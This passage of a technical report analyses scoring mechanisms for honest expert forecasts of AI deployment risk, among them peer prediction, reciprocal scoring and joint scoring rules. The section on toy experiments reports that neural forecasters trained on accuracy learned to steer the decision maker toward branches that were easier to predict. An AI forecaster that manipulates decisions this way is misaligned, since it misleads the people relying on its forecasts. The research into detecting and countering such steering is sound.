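Strict honesty requires far fewer experts. An expert with only two possible signals can't tell a small lie, because the others would recognise any forecast that fits neither signal as false. Her only credible lie is to claim the opposite signal, and under the theorem six later experts are enough to make that unprofitable. A market would still need seven experts to score even the first. To score ten on average, the office would close the market with probability 1/16 after each forecast and expect sixteen experts in total.

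Honest forecasting is guaranteed to be an equilibrium at every stage of the market if the signals that experts add are conditionally independent. Experts can share evidence, as long as everyone knows that they share it. Without conditional independence, later experts may have no new evidence with which to correct a lie. Suppose the market stands at 10%, and an expert's private evidence lowers her estimate to 4.5%. She could lie and report 20.6%, the estimate she would have reached if her evidence had pointed the other way. If nobody after her has new evidence, her report will also be the last forecast, against which she is scored. At $1,000 per unit of score, she would earn $49 by lying, compared with $20 for reporting her real estimate.

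Srinivasan and colleagues note that ordinary prediction markets, which pay according to real outcomes, guarantee an incentive for honesty under the same assumption. But an ordinary market would penalize this lie if the outcome became known.

### A report that everyone has read

Shared evidence also gives experts an easy way to agree. Suppose two experts must say whether a break-in would happen without the system, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each expert has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and both have read a published report that is right 60% of the time. The three sources are independent given the truth. The office pays each expert $100 if their answers match.

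| What both experts report | Chance of a match | Average pay | Chance that the office guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their private evidence | 58% | $58 | 74% |
| The published report | 100% | $100 | 60% |

If the two experts report their private evidence, their answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, because they match when both are right or both are wrong. The office is right 74% of the time if it follows the experts when they agree and the published report when they don't. If both experts repeat the published report, their answers always match, but the office learns nothing new.

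Honesty is still an equilibrium, because an expert whose private evidence contradicts the report has a 54% chance of matching an honest colleague if she goes with her own evidence. But both experts earn more if they both repeat the report, and they also avoid the work of investigating. They don't need to conspire to do this, since they can both take the same answer from the report.

Peer prediction has the same weakness, because two experts can earn more by copying the report than by answering honestly. With the Brier payment, two honest experts would average $756 each, and two who copied the report would get $824. Another method, correlated agreement, uses many questions. It rewards two experts for matching on the same question and subtracts matches between their answers to different questions, so always answering "yes" scores zero. But the report supports "yes" on some questions and "no"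 on others, so copying it scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while honest private answers score 0.58 − 0.5 = 0.08.

The office can correct for evidence it knows the experts share. For example, it can compare answers only across questions on which the published report gives the same answer. Experts who copy the report then match as often on different questions as on the same one, so they score zero. Honest answers based on private evidence still score about 0.08. For this to work, the experts' private evidence must still be correlated after the office accounts for what they share, and the office must know everything they share. The experts' answers don't have to be independent given the truth alone.

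### Occasional checks against the truth

In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016), Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argued that peer prediction can't avoid this problem when people can coordinate on a shared signal that takes little effort to get. They then considered an organiser who can sometimes check an answer against the truth. They found that paying for accuracy when there is a check, and a flat sum otherwise, gives stronger guarantees with fewer checks than a large set of schemes that use peer prediction.

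Suppose the office checks the two experts' answers with probability c, paying $100 for a correct answer when it checks and a flat sum when it doesn't. An expert then earns $10·c more on average by using private evidence than by relying on the published report, whatever her colleague does. If the investigation costs her $1, she will do it as long as c is above 10%.

Now suppose the office pays for matches whenever it doesn't check. Two honest experts earn 70c + 58(1 − c) dollars each, while two who copy the report earn 60c + 100(1 − c). The honest experts earn more only if c is above about 81%, because copying earns each expert $42 more without a check and only $10 less with one.

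An office with a 5% chance of learning the truth would therefore do better to raise the payment for accuracy than to pay for agreement, which would weaken the incentive to investigate. In this example, any payment above $200 for a correct answer would cover the $1 investigation.

If the office can't learn the truth, it could hire a third investigator who hasn't read the published report and score the experts against her answer. Suppose she is also right 70% of the time. An expert who answers from private evidence then matches her 58% of the time, while one who copies the report matches her 54% of the time, so answering honestly earns an extra $4 per $100. But the office has to trust the third investigator to do the work honestly, because it has nothing to score her against.

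Some later designs solve part of the problem. In a self-resolving market, experts who all give the same forecast regardless of what they know earn nothing, because none of them improves on the previous forecast. But if the first expert moves the market from 10% to 4% because of a flawed evaluation, and everyone else has read the same evaluation, the last forecast will also be 4% and she will earn $25.

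### One deployment is too few questions

Many newer mechanisms use answers to many similar questions to estimate how the experts' evidence is related, so the office doesn't need to know this in advance. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) studies mechanisms that pay two people according to the mutual information in their answers, which measures how much one person's answers reveal about the other's. It is zero if the answers are unrelated, and nobody can raise it by distorting what she reports.

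They prove that with three or fewer questions, a payment rule's expected value can equal such a measure only if the rule always pays zero on average. With four or five yes-or-no questions, there is exactly one suitable measure, up to scale. If the number of questions can vary at random, one measure needs fewer than three questions on average, but a particular run may need many more. An office that asks two experts about one deployment has only one pair of answers.

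Whoever runs the forecast could split the question into parts, for example by asking about 20 regions. But these mechanisms for scoring experts against each other assume that the pairs of answers are independent draws from the same distribution. The 20 answers would all concern the same system and year, and one flawed evaluation could distort all of them. Past deployments would provide separate questions, but attackers, rival systems and the experts' methods change from one deployment to the next.

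Mutual information would also reward private evidence very little. Suppose the two experts could report both their private evidence and the published report. Under Shannon's standard measure, repeating the published report alone is worth 1 bit, and reporting everything is worth 1.017 bits. Full honesty still pays the most, but less than 2% of the payment depends on the private evidence, so an expert would skip the investigation if it cost more than that.

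### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that works with a single question and is easy to explain. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into separate teams. Each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this has several equilibria. They imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century. All three could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. If they earn a prize only when all three agree, then once they agree on any of these answers, nobody can gain by being the only one to change. But if everyone knows that at least one of them will do the careful work, and that careful work leads everyone to the same answer, 500 million is the only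 equilibrium left.

An expert scored against another team's median still has a reason to leave out unusual evidence, because the other team may not have found it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same evidence, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of them will. For a team of twelve, the chance is 72%. Whoever finds the evidence must then persuade enough of the team to move its median.

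They also give a mathematical model in which a forecaster cares about both the truth and the prize. Each forecaster has only her own unbiased estimate and no prior view. Her estimate is then also her best guess of everyone else's average, so she reports it. A larger prize makes her work harder to improve her estimate.

Shared evidence changes that result. Members of the earlier panel give equal weight to a shared evaluation pointing to 4% and private evidence pointing to 12%. An expert who believes 8% expects her colleagues to average 6%, so her best report is 6%. Her colleagues have the same reason to move towards 4%, which lowers her best report again. If they all follow this reasoning, everyone reports 4%.

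An expert who also cares about accuracy still gives her private evidence some weight. If α is how much she cares about being right and π is the strength of the prize, that weight is α/(2α + π) in equilibrium, compared with one half if she is honest. She reports 6.7% if α and π are equal, and 4.8% if π is eight times α. A larger prize, which was meant to improve the forecasts, therefore also moves them closer to the flawed evaluation.

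### What the reciprocal-scoring experiments found

Karger and colleagues first tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions with known answers, including oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases on 30 June 2021. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. The first competed for prizes based on the outcomes, the second competed to match a panel of 17 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments), and the third received no reward for accuracy. Their median scores on a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. The first two groups were statistically indistinguishable, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, the first group did slightly better than the second (−0.61 against −0.51).

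Lehmann notes that these participants were trying to match a separate panel of stronger forecasters, not each other. They probably assumed that the panel would be close to the truth. The experiment is good evidence that people will work for such a reward, but weaker evidence about five equally qualified experts who score one another after reading the same evaluation.

The second study is closer to the office's problem. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records predicted how many people in the United States would die of COVID-19 that year. They then predicted the number again under each of 13 hypothetical policies (eleven single measures and two bundles). During the two-week exercise, they worked alone for four days and then discussed the questions within their teams. Karger and colleagues told them to assume that each policy took effect immediately and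 that nothing else changed, so they didn't have to consider what sort of crisis would lead a government to adopt the policy.

The forecasters expected the largest effect, about 48,000 fewer deaths, from a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. They expected 27,500 fewer from the stay-at-home order alone, 20,750 fewer from the mask mandate and no effect in 2020 from a $20 billion vaccine prize. The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The correlation was 0.85 for deaths in 2021, for which they considered only five of the policies.

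This shows that the method gives repeatable answers, because a similar team with similar information would probably have produced much the same ranking. It doesn't show that the ranking was right, since both teams drew on published epidemiological models, clinical papers and news stories, and would probably have agreed even if those sources were wrong. Both teams also worked under reciprocal scoring, so the study can't show how much the payment contributed.

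Nobody can observe what the 13 policies would have done, but the forecasts without them can be compared with what happened. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the country reported almost 379,000. The error of 99,000 is about twice the largest effect the forecasters predicted for any policy. For 2021 they predicted 110,000 deaths and put only a 5% chance on more than 300,000, but the count had reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September. If a forecaster makes the same error with and without a policy, the error cancels out of her estimate of the policy's effect. But a measure that slows infection would probably save more lives in a larger epidemic, so underestimating the epidemic could distort that estimate too.

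Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later studies of similar measures. Some results matched it, such as the finding that bans on very large gatherings did relatively little. Other studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single measure, though the definitions differed.

They also surveyed the forecasters anonymously. Of the 19 who completed the survey, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Seven agreed that they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's "even if it was objectively inaccurate". Three thought they might have had information that the other team lacked. The sample is small, but these responses are consistent with the payment encouraging some people to follow the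 group.

Lehmann describes two other relevant experiments. In one, scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy on low-probability events about as much as the Brier score did. In the other, people who predicted film revenues did much better when scored against the actual figures than against the group's median, but one set of films may have been harder to predict than the other.

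### Leaving an expert's report out of her answer key

The office must also decide whose reports go into the answer key. It could pay every expert according to the panel's joint conclusion, or score each expert against a key made only from the others' reports. *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna's July 2026 paper, compares these designs in a simple model where the office wants to know whether two unknown yes-or-no facts differ. For each fact, k experts have conditionally independent signals that are right with probability p. The office takes a majority vote on each fact and combines the results in a shared record.

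If an expert's pay depends only on the shared record and the truth, her report matters only when the other k − 1 experts on her fact split evenly. For each dollar at stake, her gain from honesty is therefore at most the probability of a tie:

C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2)·[p(1 − p)]^((k − 1)/2),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m people from n. This holds even if the office eventually learns the truth.

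The alternative is to pay her a dollar if she matches the majority of the other k − 1 experts, with a coin toss to settle ties. If that majority is right with probability μ, honesty gains her

(2p − 1)(2μ − 1).

With signals that are 70% accurate, the two formulas give:

| Experts per fact | Shared record: most that honesty can gain, per dollar | Leave-one-out key: gain from honesty, per dollar |
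|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42 cents | 16 cents |
| 5 | 26 cents | 23 cents |
| 7 | 19 cents | 27 cents |
| 11 | 10 cents | 32 cents |
| 21 | 3 cents | 37 cents |
| 51 | 0.1 cents | 40 cents |

As the panel grows, ties become rare and the first incentive disappears. The second approaches 2p − 1, or 40 cents, because the others' majority is almost always right. For panels of three or five, the comparison is inconclusive because the shared-record figure is only an upper limit, and perhaps no actual payment rule reaches it.

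The key used to score an expert must not be influenced by her own report. If an AI model reads every report and writes the keys, her wording may affect her own key. Della Penna shows that if a key's probabilities can differ by up to ε from those of a key she can't influence, honesty can lose up to 2ε per dollar. With 21 experts and an ε of 5 percentage points, that is up to 10 of the 37 cents. Raising the payment doesn't help, because the incentive to manipulate the key grows in proportion.

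The leave-one-out result depends on conditional independence. An honest expert matches the others' majority if both are right or both are wrong, and Della Penna writes the probability of this as

pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ).

Multiplying p by μ is valid only if the expert's signal is independent of the majority's answer once the truth is fixed. With 21 experts, this gives her a 69% chance of matching the majority if she reports what she saw, and a 31% chance if she reports the opposite.

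Suppose instead that the other 20 all repeat a published report that is right 60% of the time. Their majority is then right 60% of the time, no matter how many there are. An expert who reports her private evidence matches the majority 54% of the time, while one who repeats the report always matches it. Leaving her answer out of the key doesn't remove the evidence she shares with her colleagues. *Beyond Self-Resolution* lists errors common to all the experts as a risk of using peers as the key.

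A minority of copiers can cause this. Suppose a fraction s of a large panel repeats the published report and the rest honestly report private evidence that is 70% accurate. When the report is wrong, the share of correct answers is about 0.7(1 − s), which falls below one half once s exceeds 2/7 (about 29%). Below that threshold, the majority is nearly always right, so an expert matches it 70% of the time by reporting her own evidence and 60% of the time by repeating the report. Above it, the majority nearly always agrees with the report, so the remaining honest experts would score higher by copying the report too.

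## Competing experts and separate panels

When the office scores experts against a colleague's forecast, experts who have all read the same report earn the most by repeating it. If the office can observe an outcome, it can score the forecasts against that outcome instead and pay each expert for being more accurate than the others. This removes each expert's reason to steer the decision, as long as all the experts know the same things.

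### Subtracting the rivals' score

Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, proposed paying forecasters relative to the average of the others, for ordinary events that don't depend on a decision. Rubi Hudson applied the idea to decisions in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Suppose n experts forecast every branch, and the office then takes one of them. Write qᵢ for expert i's forecast for that branch, Y for the outcome and s for a strictly proper score. Her payment is

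Sᵢ = s(Y, qᵢ) − [the sum of s(Y, qⱼ) over the other experts] / (n − 1).

She can't change her rivals' forecasts, so once the office has chosen a branch, she still does best by reporting what she believes about it. The subtraction matters before the choice. Take the Brier score and a single rival. If the true risk in the chosen branch is p, she reports a and the rival reports b, their expected penalties are p(1 − p) + (p − a)² and p(1 − p) + (p − b)². Her expected joint score is the rival's penalty minus hers:

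(p − b)² − (p − a)².

The term p(1 − p), which makes some branches easier to predict than others, cancels. A single expert could earn an extra $51.60 by steering the office to the easier branch, but with an honest rival she gains nothing, because steering improves the rival's score by the same amount.

Hudson gives a medical example. Some intensive-care patients have a 90% chance of dying with ordinary care and a 20% chance with extra care. A single forecaster expects a Brier penalty of 0.09 if they get ordinary care and 0.16 if they get extra care, so she does best to claim that extra care would make things worse. Suppose a rival correctly reports the 20% risk, and the hospital acts on it by giving extra care. If the first forecaster claimed that 95% would die with extra care, she expects to lose (0.20 − 0.95)² × $1,000 = $562.50 to the rival.

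### Why the lies unravel

In that example the hospital believed the more favourable of two conflicting forecasts. Hudson's main theorem requires this rule, called optimistic, under which the decision maker judges each option only by the forecast that makes it look best. The office would therefore judge each branch by the lowest risk that any expert gives for it. The theorem also assumes that all the experts know the same true probabilities. It shows that in every equilibrium the office takes the option it would take if it knew those probabilities too, and all the experts are honest about that option.

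The proof first shows that an honest expert can never expect a payment below zero, because nobody can expect a better score than hers. The payments add up to zero, so in equilibrium everyone must expect exactly zero. The rest of the proof shows that a successful lie would let somebody expect to earn more than zero.

Suppose the office accepts up to 8 percentage points of added risk, and the true risks are 10% with deployment and 4% without. If two experts both report 13% for deployment, the office wrongly withholds the system. Either expert can switch to 10%. The office believes the lower figure and deploys, and the expert who switched expects to win 0.03² × $1,000 = $0.90 from her rival.

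Lies in the other direction also fail. Suppose the deployment risk is 14%, so the office should withhold, but both experts say 10%. If one honestly switches to 14%, the office still believes the other and deploys, and she expects to win $1.60. She can profit from the other expert's lie only because her correction doesn't change the decision.

An office worried about safety would find this rule hard to follow, because if one expert forecasts a 30% risk and another forecasts 10%, it has to act on the 10%. Hudson admits that a decision maker may be unwilling to discard half of the information when experts disagree. In the theorem's equilibrium, experts never disagree about the chosen option, but real experts make errors. If five honest experts estimate a 10% risk with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, the lowest of their forecasts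 will average about 6.5%.

With two experts, the office can average the forecasts instead, if its preferences meet a standard condition that expected-value maximizers satisfy. Averaging can fail with larger panels. If five experts all claim that deployment is certain to cause an incident, no single expert can move the average far enough to get the system deployed, so none of them can gain by telling the truth. Following one expert chosen at random avoids this problem for a panel of any size.

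The method also works when there are many options. An office with eight release plans could compare the best of four plans with the best of the other four, then keep splitting the winning group until one plan remains, which takes three comparisons. Hudson proves that experts remain honest throughout this search, even though early forecasts affect which questions come later.

Othman and Sandholm had proved that no symmetric score could do this with a single expert. Hudson also proves that no other symmetric payment can do it with several. The 2025 conference version of *Joint Scoring Rules* states this uniqueness theorem more carefully than the 2024 preprint. The theorem applies to any symmetric payment that always leads to the right decision in equilibrium, whatever the decision maker prefers, and strictly rewards honesty about whichever option is taken. Such a payment must be a strictly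 proper score minus the average of the rivals' scores, possibly plus an amount that depends only on the rivals' forecasts. The theorem doesn't cover shares in a project's value, because they treat good and bad outcomes differently.

### The toy experiments

Hudson tested the joint score on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A separate random network set the true probabilities. The simulated decision maker chose actions at random, but was more likely to choose those with better forecasts. Training let each forecasting network learn how its forecasts affected that choice.

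Networks that Hudson trained on accuracy alone learned to steer the decision maker. They became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took, but their accuracy across all actions rose early on and then fell sharply. With networks trained on the joint score, both kinds of accuracy kept improving, and the decision maker's results improved for longer and reached a higher level.

In a second experiment, Hudson took networks that had already learned to steer and trained them on the joint score. The competitors were two slightly different forecasts from the same network. This training reduced steering faster and further than removing the incentive to steer did. The results were similar with the Brier score, with averaged forecasts and with more than two competitors.

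These experiments show that a learning system can respond to the incentive as the theory predicts, but they are weaker evidence about real panels. The two competitors were always versions of one network, and neither had evidence that the other lacked. Their forecasts differed only because Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network. The decision maker also chose at random, which by itself gives forecasts about less favoured actions some chance of being tested.

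### Honesty about the branch not taken

The joint score uses only the forecasts for the branch the office takes. An expert loses nothing by being honest about the other branch, but she usually gains nothing either. Boeken and colleagues prove a similar limit for a single expert.

Competition puts some limit on lies about the untaken branch if the office can observe the outcome either way. Suppose both experts honestly report a 10% risk for deployment, but one reports 7% for no deployment when the true risk is 4%, and the office deploys. Her rival can report just under 2% for no deployment, which makes the added risk appear to exceed 8 points, so the office withholds the system. The rival is wrong by about 2 percentage points and the liar by 3, so the rival expects to win almost 50 cents. By this reasoning, both experts' reports for no deployment must stay between 2% and 6% in equilibrium.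 The office can therefore infer that deployment adds between 4 and 8 points of risk, when the true figure is 6.

Hudson offers two ways to get exact honesty. The first is a rule that the office always takes an option the experts disagree about, if there is one, so that any lie leads to a test. But if two honest experts reported 4.0% and 4.1% for no deployment, the office would have to withhold the system however useful it was, and a similar disagreement about deployment could make it release a very dangerous one. Hudson acknowledges that the rule works only if the experts make no errors.

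The second is a partial lottery. An office with competing experts can limit the lottery to options it would accept if it knew the true risks, and still strictly reward honesty about each of those options. It also doesn't have to divide the payments by each branch's probability, although a lie about a branch with a 1% chance then costs the expert, on average, only 1% of what it would if that branch were certain.

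### Three ways the competition fails

The theorem assumes that every option produces an outcome the office can score, and that the experts hold the same correct beliefs. Dropping these assumptions leads to three failures. These follow from the formula, but Hudson does not prove them.

*Nobody can profit by exposing a lie about Y(0) under one-sided observation.* When the expert reported 7% instead of 4%, her rival won money by getting the system withheld and waiting for the outcome. If withholding produces no observed outcome, the rival has nothing to win, and the expert could report 40% just as safely.

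Such lies can also persist when they lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the true risks are 14% with deployment and 4% without, and both experts report 14% and 10%. The added risk looks like 4 points instead of 10, so the office deploys. Either expert could prevent this by reporting 4% for no deployment, but she would score zero either way. The joint score gives her no reason to start the lie, but even a small outside interest in getting the system released would be reason enough.

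*Experts with identical evidence score zero however wrong they are.* Suppose five experts read the same flawed evaluation and all report a 4% deployment risk when the real figure is 12%. Under an ordinary Brier payment, the error would cost each of them $6.40 on average. Under the joint score, their penalties are equal every year, so each receives zero. The office therefore can't learn from these payments how accurate its panel is.

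An expert who finds the flaw on her own has a reason to report it. If she says 12% while the other four say 4%, she expects to win $6.40 if the office deploys. Scoring experts against each other's forecasts would be worse, because it would penalize her for disagreeing. But under the optimistic rule, the office deploys because it believes the other four, so she is paid only if it ignores her warning. If it withholds the system because of her warning and can't observe what follows, she gets nothing.

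The experts as a group would also prefer not to look for flaws. If investigating costs $1 and all five find the flaw, each scores zero and ends up a dollar worse off than if none had looked. An ordinary Brier payment would have rewarded all five for finding it.

*An expert whose only advantage over her rival is better information about the deployment risk wants the office to deploy.* Suppose she believes this risk is 10%, her rival reports 14%, and both report 4% for no deployment. If the office deploys, she expects a joint score of (0.10 − 0.14)² = 0.0016, or $1.60. If it withholds the system, she expects a score of zero, even if everyone can see the outcome, because the two forecasts for that branch are the same.

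Suppose the office accepts at most 5 points of added risk. Her honest forecasts imply 6 points, so the office would withhold the system. If she reports 9% for deployment, the office deploys, and she expects 0.0016 − 0.0001 = 0.0015, or $1.50. If the office averages the forecasts, she can change its decision without lowering her expected payment. She reports an honest 10% for deployment but raises her no-deployment forecast from 4% to 10%. The averages are then 12% and 7%, so the office deploys and she expects the full $1.60.

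The rival loses whatever she wins, so a rival who knows that the 14% is a poor estimate wants the system withheld. The two motives don't cancel out, because the expert who can sway the decision at a smaller loss in score gets the outcome they want, regardless of whether deployment is a good idea. The experts are indifferent to the decision only if they expect to be equally accurate in both branches.

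Hudson says the main theoretical problem left to solve is that experts have different information, and suggests studying what happens as they learn one another's information over time. Using two copies of one AI model would remove most differences in knowledge, but the copies would also share nearly all their errors, which would bring back the second failure.

The experts must also have no incentive beyond the joint score. *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters* models people who receive a proper score but also want to beat a rival, and finds that they should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. If a rival honestly reports 10%, an expert who reports 9% will score better in every year without an incident, which is 90% of the time. If the office will rehire only the winner, she has a strong reason to report 9%. Serious incidents are usually unlikely,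 so the exaggeration will usually understate the risk.

### Competing over which outcomes matter

So far the office has chosen the question and the experts have only supplied probabilities. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) ask how to get experts to say which outcomes the decision maker needs to distinguish. Their example is a choice between keeping an old software system and deploying a new one.

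| Outcome | Value | Chance with old system | Chance with new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The old system is worth 7.6 on average and the new one 7.45, so the manager should keep the old one. Merging the two good outcomes into one category doesn't change that. If the manager also merges the two kinds of failure, and assumes they are equally likely within the category, the new system looks better, at 7.75 against 7.4, because the forecast no longer shows that most of the new system's failures are major.

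In Hudson and colleagues' "second opinion" method, one expert proposes a short list of outcomes and another may split them further. Both earn more when the list is simpler, but if the split changes the decision, the second expert wins a large bonus at the first one's expense. The first expert therefore does best by offering the simplest list for which no further detail would change the decision. In another version, the first expert can respond to the second, and the result is the simplest list that leads to the same decision as full information. The researchers prove that no payment to a single expert can achieve either result in general.

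Experiments tested the method with AI models. In one, a model learned to reveal about 35 pixels of a handwritten digit on average, and a second model still recognised more than 98.5% of the digits. In another, models chose software tests to help a weaker model decide which of two programs was better. Given a plain request, Claude Opus 5 produced nearly 14 tests on average. Prompts that described the competition led to fewer tests and more correct decisions than ordinary prompts did.

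When the experts also supply the probabilities, Hudson and colleagues combine this method with the joint score. They still assume that both experts have the same beliefs, and the combined method still only weakly rewards honesty about the untaken option. Their experiments use the same model for every expert, so they don't test what happens when experts know different things.

In the combined design, the payment for accuracy is large enough to outweigh the bonus, which deters a second expert from inventing a reason to change the decision. One-sided observation would also weaken this deterrent. If her invented reason leads the office to withhold the system, the office never observes an outcome that could prove her wrong, and she keeps the bonus.

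### One panel to advise and another to score

Separate panels are a simpler way to stop experts from steering the decision. One group of experts advises the office for a flat fee. A second group gives sealed forecasts for both branches. The office opens these only after it has decided, then scores the forecasts for the branch it took. A member of the second panel can't affect the decision, so she has no reason to misreport, even if she knows much more than her colleagues.

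The drawback is a selection gap, because the scored panel can infer something about the advisers' evidence from the decision. Suppose the advisers run the safety test from the earlier example, and the office deploys only if the test raises no flag. The scored panel might know nothing about the system, might have run an equally good test of its own, or might have seen the advisers' result.

| What the scored panel knows | Its estimate of the risk if someone imposed deployment | The forecast that pays best |
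|---|---|---|
| No test result | 10% | 4.5% |
| Its own test, no flag | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Its own test, flag | 27.5% | 14.0% |
| The advisers' test, no flag | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| The advisers' test, flag | 27.5% | Never scored |

The third row is the most worrying. The panel has found a warning sign and thinks that imposing deployment would carry a 27.5% risk. But the office will score the deployment forecast only if the advisers' test found nothing, which would make the warning less alarming, so the panel's best report is 14%. That is an honest answer to the question the panel is paid to answer, but it is only about half the risk the panel sees in imposing deployment.

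The gap disappears if the second panel sees everything the advisers saw. Its forecasts are then what the advisers would have said if they were honest, including any mistakes in their shared evidence. That would be a useful check on the advisers' honesty, but the office can make it only after deciding. If the office reads the sealed forecasts first and lets them influence the decision, the second panel can again steer that decision.

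The main weakness of separate panels is that the office must base its decision on forecasts from people with no financial reason to be accurate, because it can't use the forecasts from the panel with honest incentives. An office that can observe the outcome in either branch could instead give the advisers shares in the value of the result, as Oesterheld and Conitzer propose, and use the second panel to forecast what will follow from the advice. If the office can observe the outcome only when it deploys a system, neither payment works when it withholds one.

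### Judging the decision maker by the record

An office could also try to learn from experience whose judgement to trust. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) considers a decision maker and an adviser who each repeatedly choose an option. The public sees both choices, but only the outcome of the decision maker's choice. One of the two knows everything the other knows and more, and both care only about being judged the better informed. Babichenko asks whether an observer can eventually tell which of them is better informed.

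The main results concern scoring tests, which give each round a number and pick a winner from the average. If the decision maker and the adviser choose simultaneously, some scoring test works. With two options, the decision maker gains the value of the outcome if their choices match and loses it if they differ. She wants to match the adviser, who wants to avoid a match.

To see how this reveals information, suppose one option is worth 9 and the other 1. Because a match on the better option is worth so much more, the adviser could exploit the decision maker unless she chooses that option exactly 10% of the time. If she doesn't know which option is better, she can't follow that strategy, and a better-informed adviser will gradually win. If she is the better informed, she can always guarantee an average of at least zero, and the test counts ties as wins for her.

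The test therefore makes her take the worse option 90% of the time. Babichenko proves that every scoring test has a version of this defect. With two options, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee the decision maker more than half of the value she could have achieved by only trying to choose well, and tossing a coin already guarantees half.

If one expert chooses after seeing the other's choice, no scoring test can in general identify which of them is better informed. This case is more realistic, since critics usually respond to a decision already announced.

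An exception arises when one option is risky and the other is safe, meaning that its value is fixed and known. A scoring test then exists if the adviser speaks first. The adviser scores zero in any round where the decision maker takes the safe option. If she takes the risky one, the score is how much better or worse the adviser's recommendation was than the alternative. If the decision maker chooses first, identification is again impossible. An adviser may know that the decision maker was wrong to take the safe option, but the public never sees what the risky one would have produced.

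Deploying an AI system is like choosing the risky option, and withholding it is like choosing the safe one. Suppose the office values withholding at 96 points, and deployment at 108 in a quiet year and 8 after an incident. The adviser puts the risk of an incident at 10% and recommends deployment. The office has better evidence that the risk is 20%, which makes deployment worth 88 points on average. If the office withholds the system, the round scores zero. If it deploys, it expects to gain 96 − 88 = 8 points in the test, because it expects the adviser's recommendation to do worse on average than withholding. The office can therefore show that its evidence is better only by deploying systems it knows are too dangerous.

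The 96 points also depend on the risk without deployment being exactly 4%. If that risk is uncertain and nobody can observe the outcome, withholding isn't a safe option in Babichenko's sense. The positive result therefore applies only after the office has settled the risk without deployment, which is the figure it wanted to ask about.

More complicated tests can avoid some of the damage when the choices are simultaneous. An observer could run the test only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which become rarer over time, and reward good outcomes in all the others. This identifies the better-informed party with a probability as close to one as the observer likes and loses none of the value in the long run. But it needs a very long record. Even for the basic test, Babichenko's proof covers a better-informed adviser with an average edge of 0.1 points per round only after 160,000 rounds. This bound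 is conservative, but no office will make anywhere near that many comparable deployment decisions.

When the decision maker chooses first, Babichenko shows that even these tests can't both identify the better-informed party and give her a reason to choose well. The proof compares two situations. In both, the decision maker has a signal that is right 75% of the time, and she takes the risky option when the signal favors it. In the first, the adviser knows nothing. In the second, the adviser sees her signal and, whenever she chooses the safe option, knows what the risky one would have yielded. The public sees the same pattern of decisions and outcomes in both situations, and the uninformed adviser can imitate whatever the informed one would do.

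The difficulty arises partly because the two parties communicate only through their choices. If they must also forecast the outcome of the option that the decision maker takes, an observer can compare their average squared errors, and the better-informed party will have the lower error. This comparison is the zero-sum joint score with the Brier rule, summed over many decisions. It ranks people by what they know about the options taken, so under one-sided observation, an adviser whose only advantage is understanding better what happens without deployment would tie with a decision maker who lacks that advantage.
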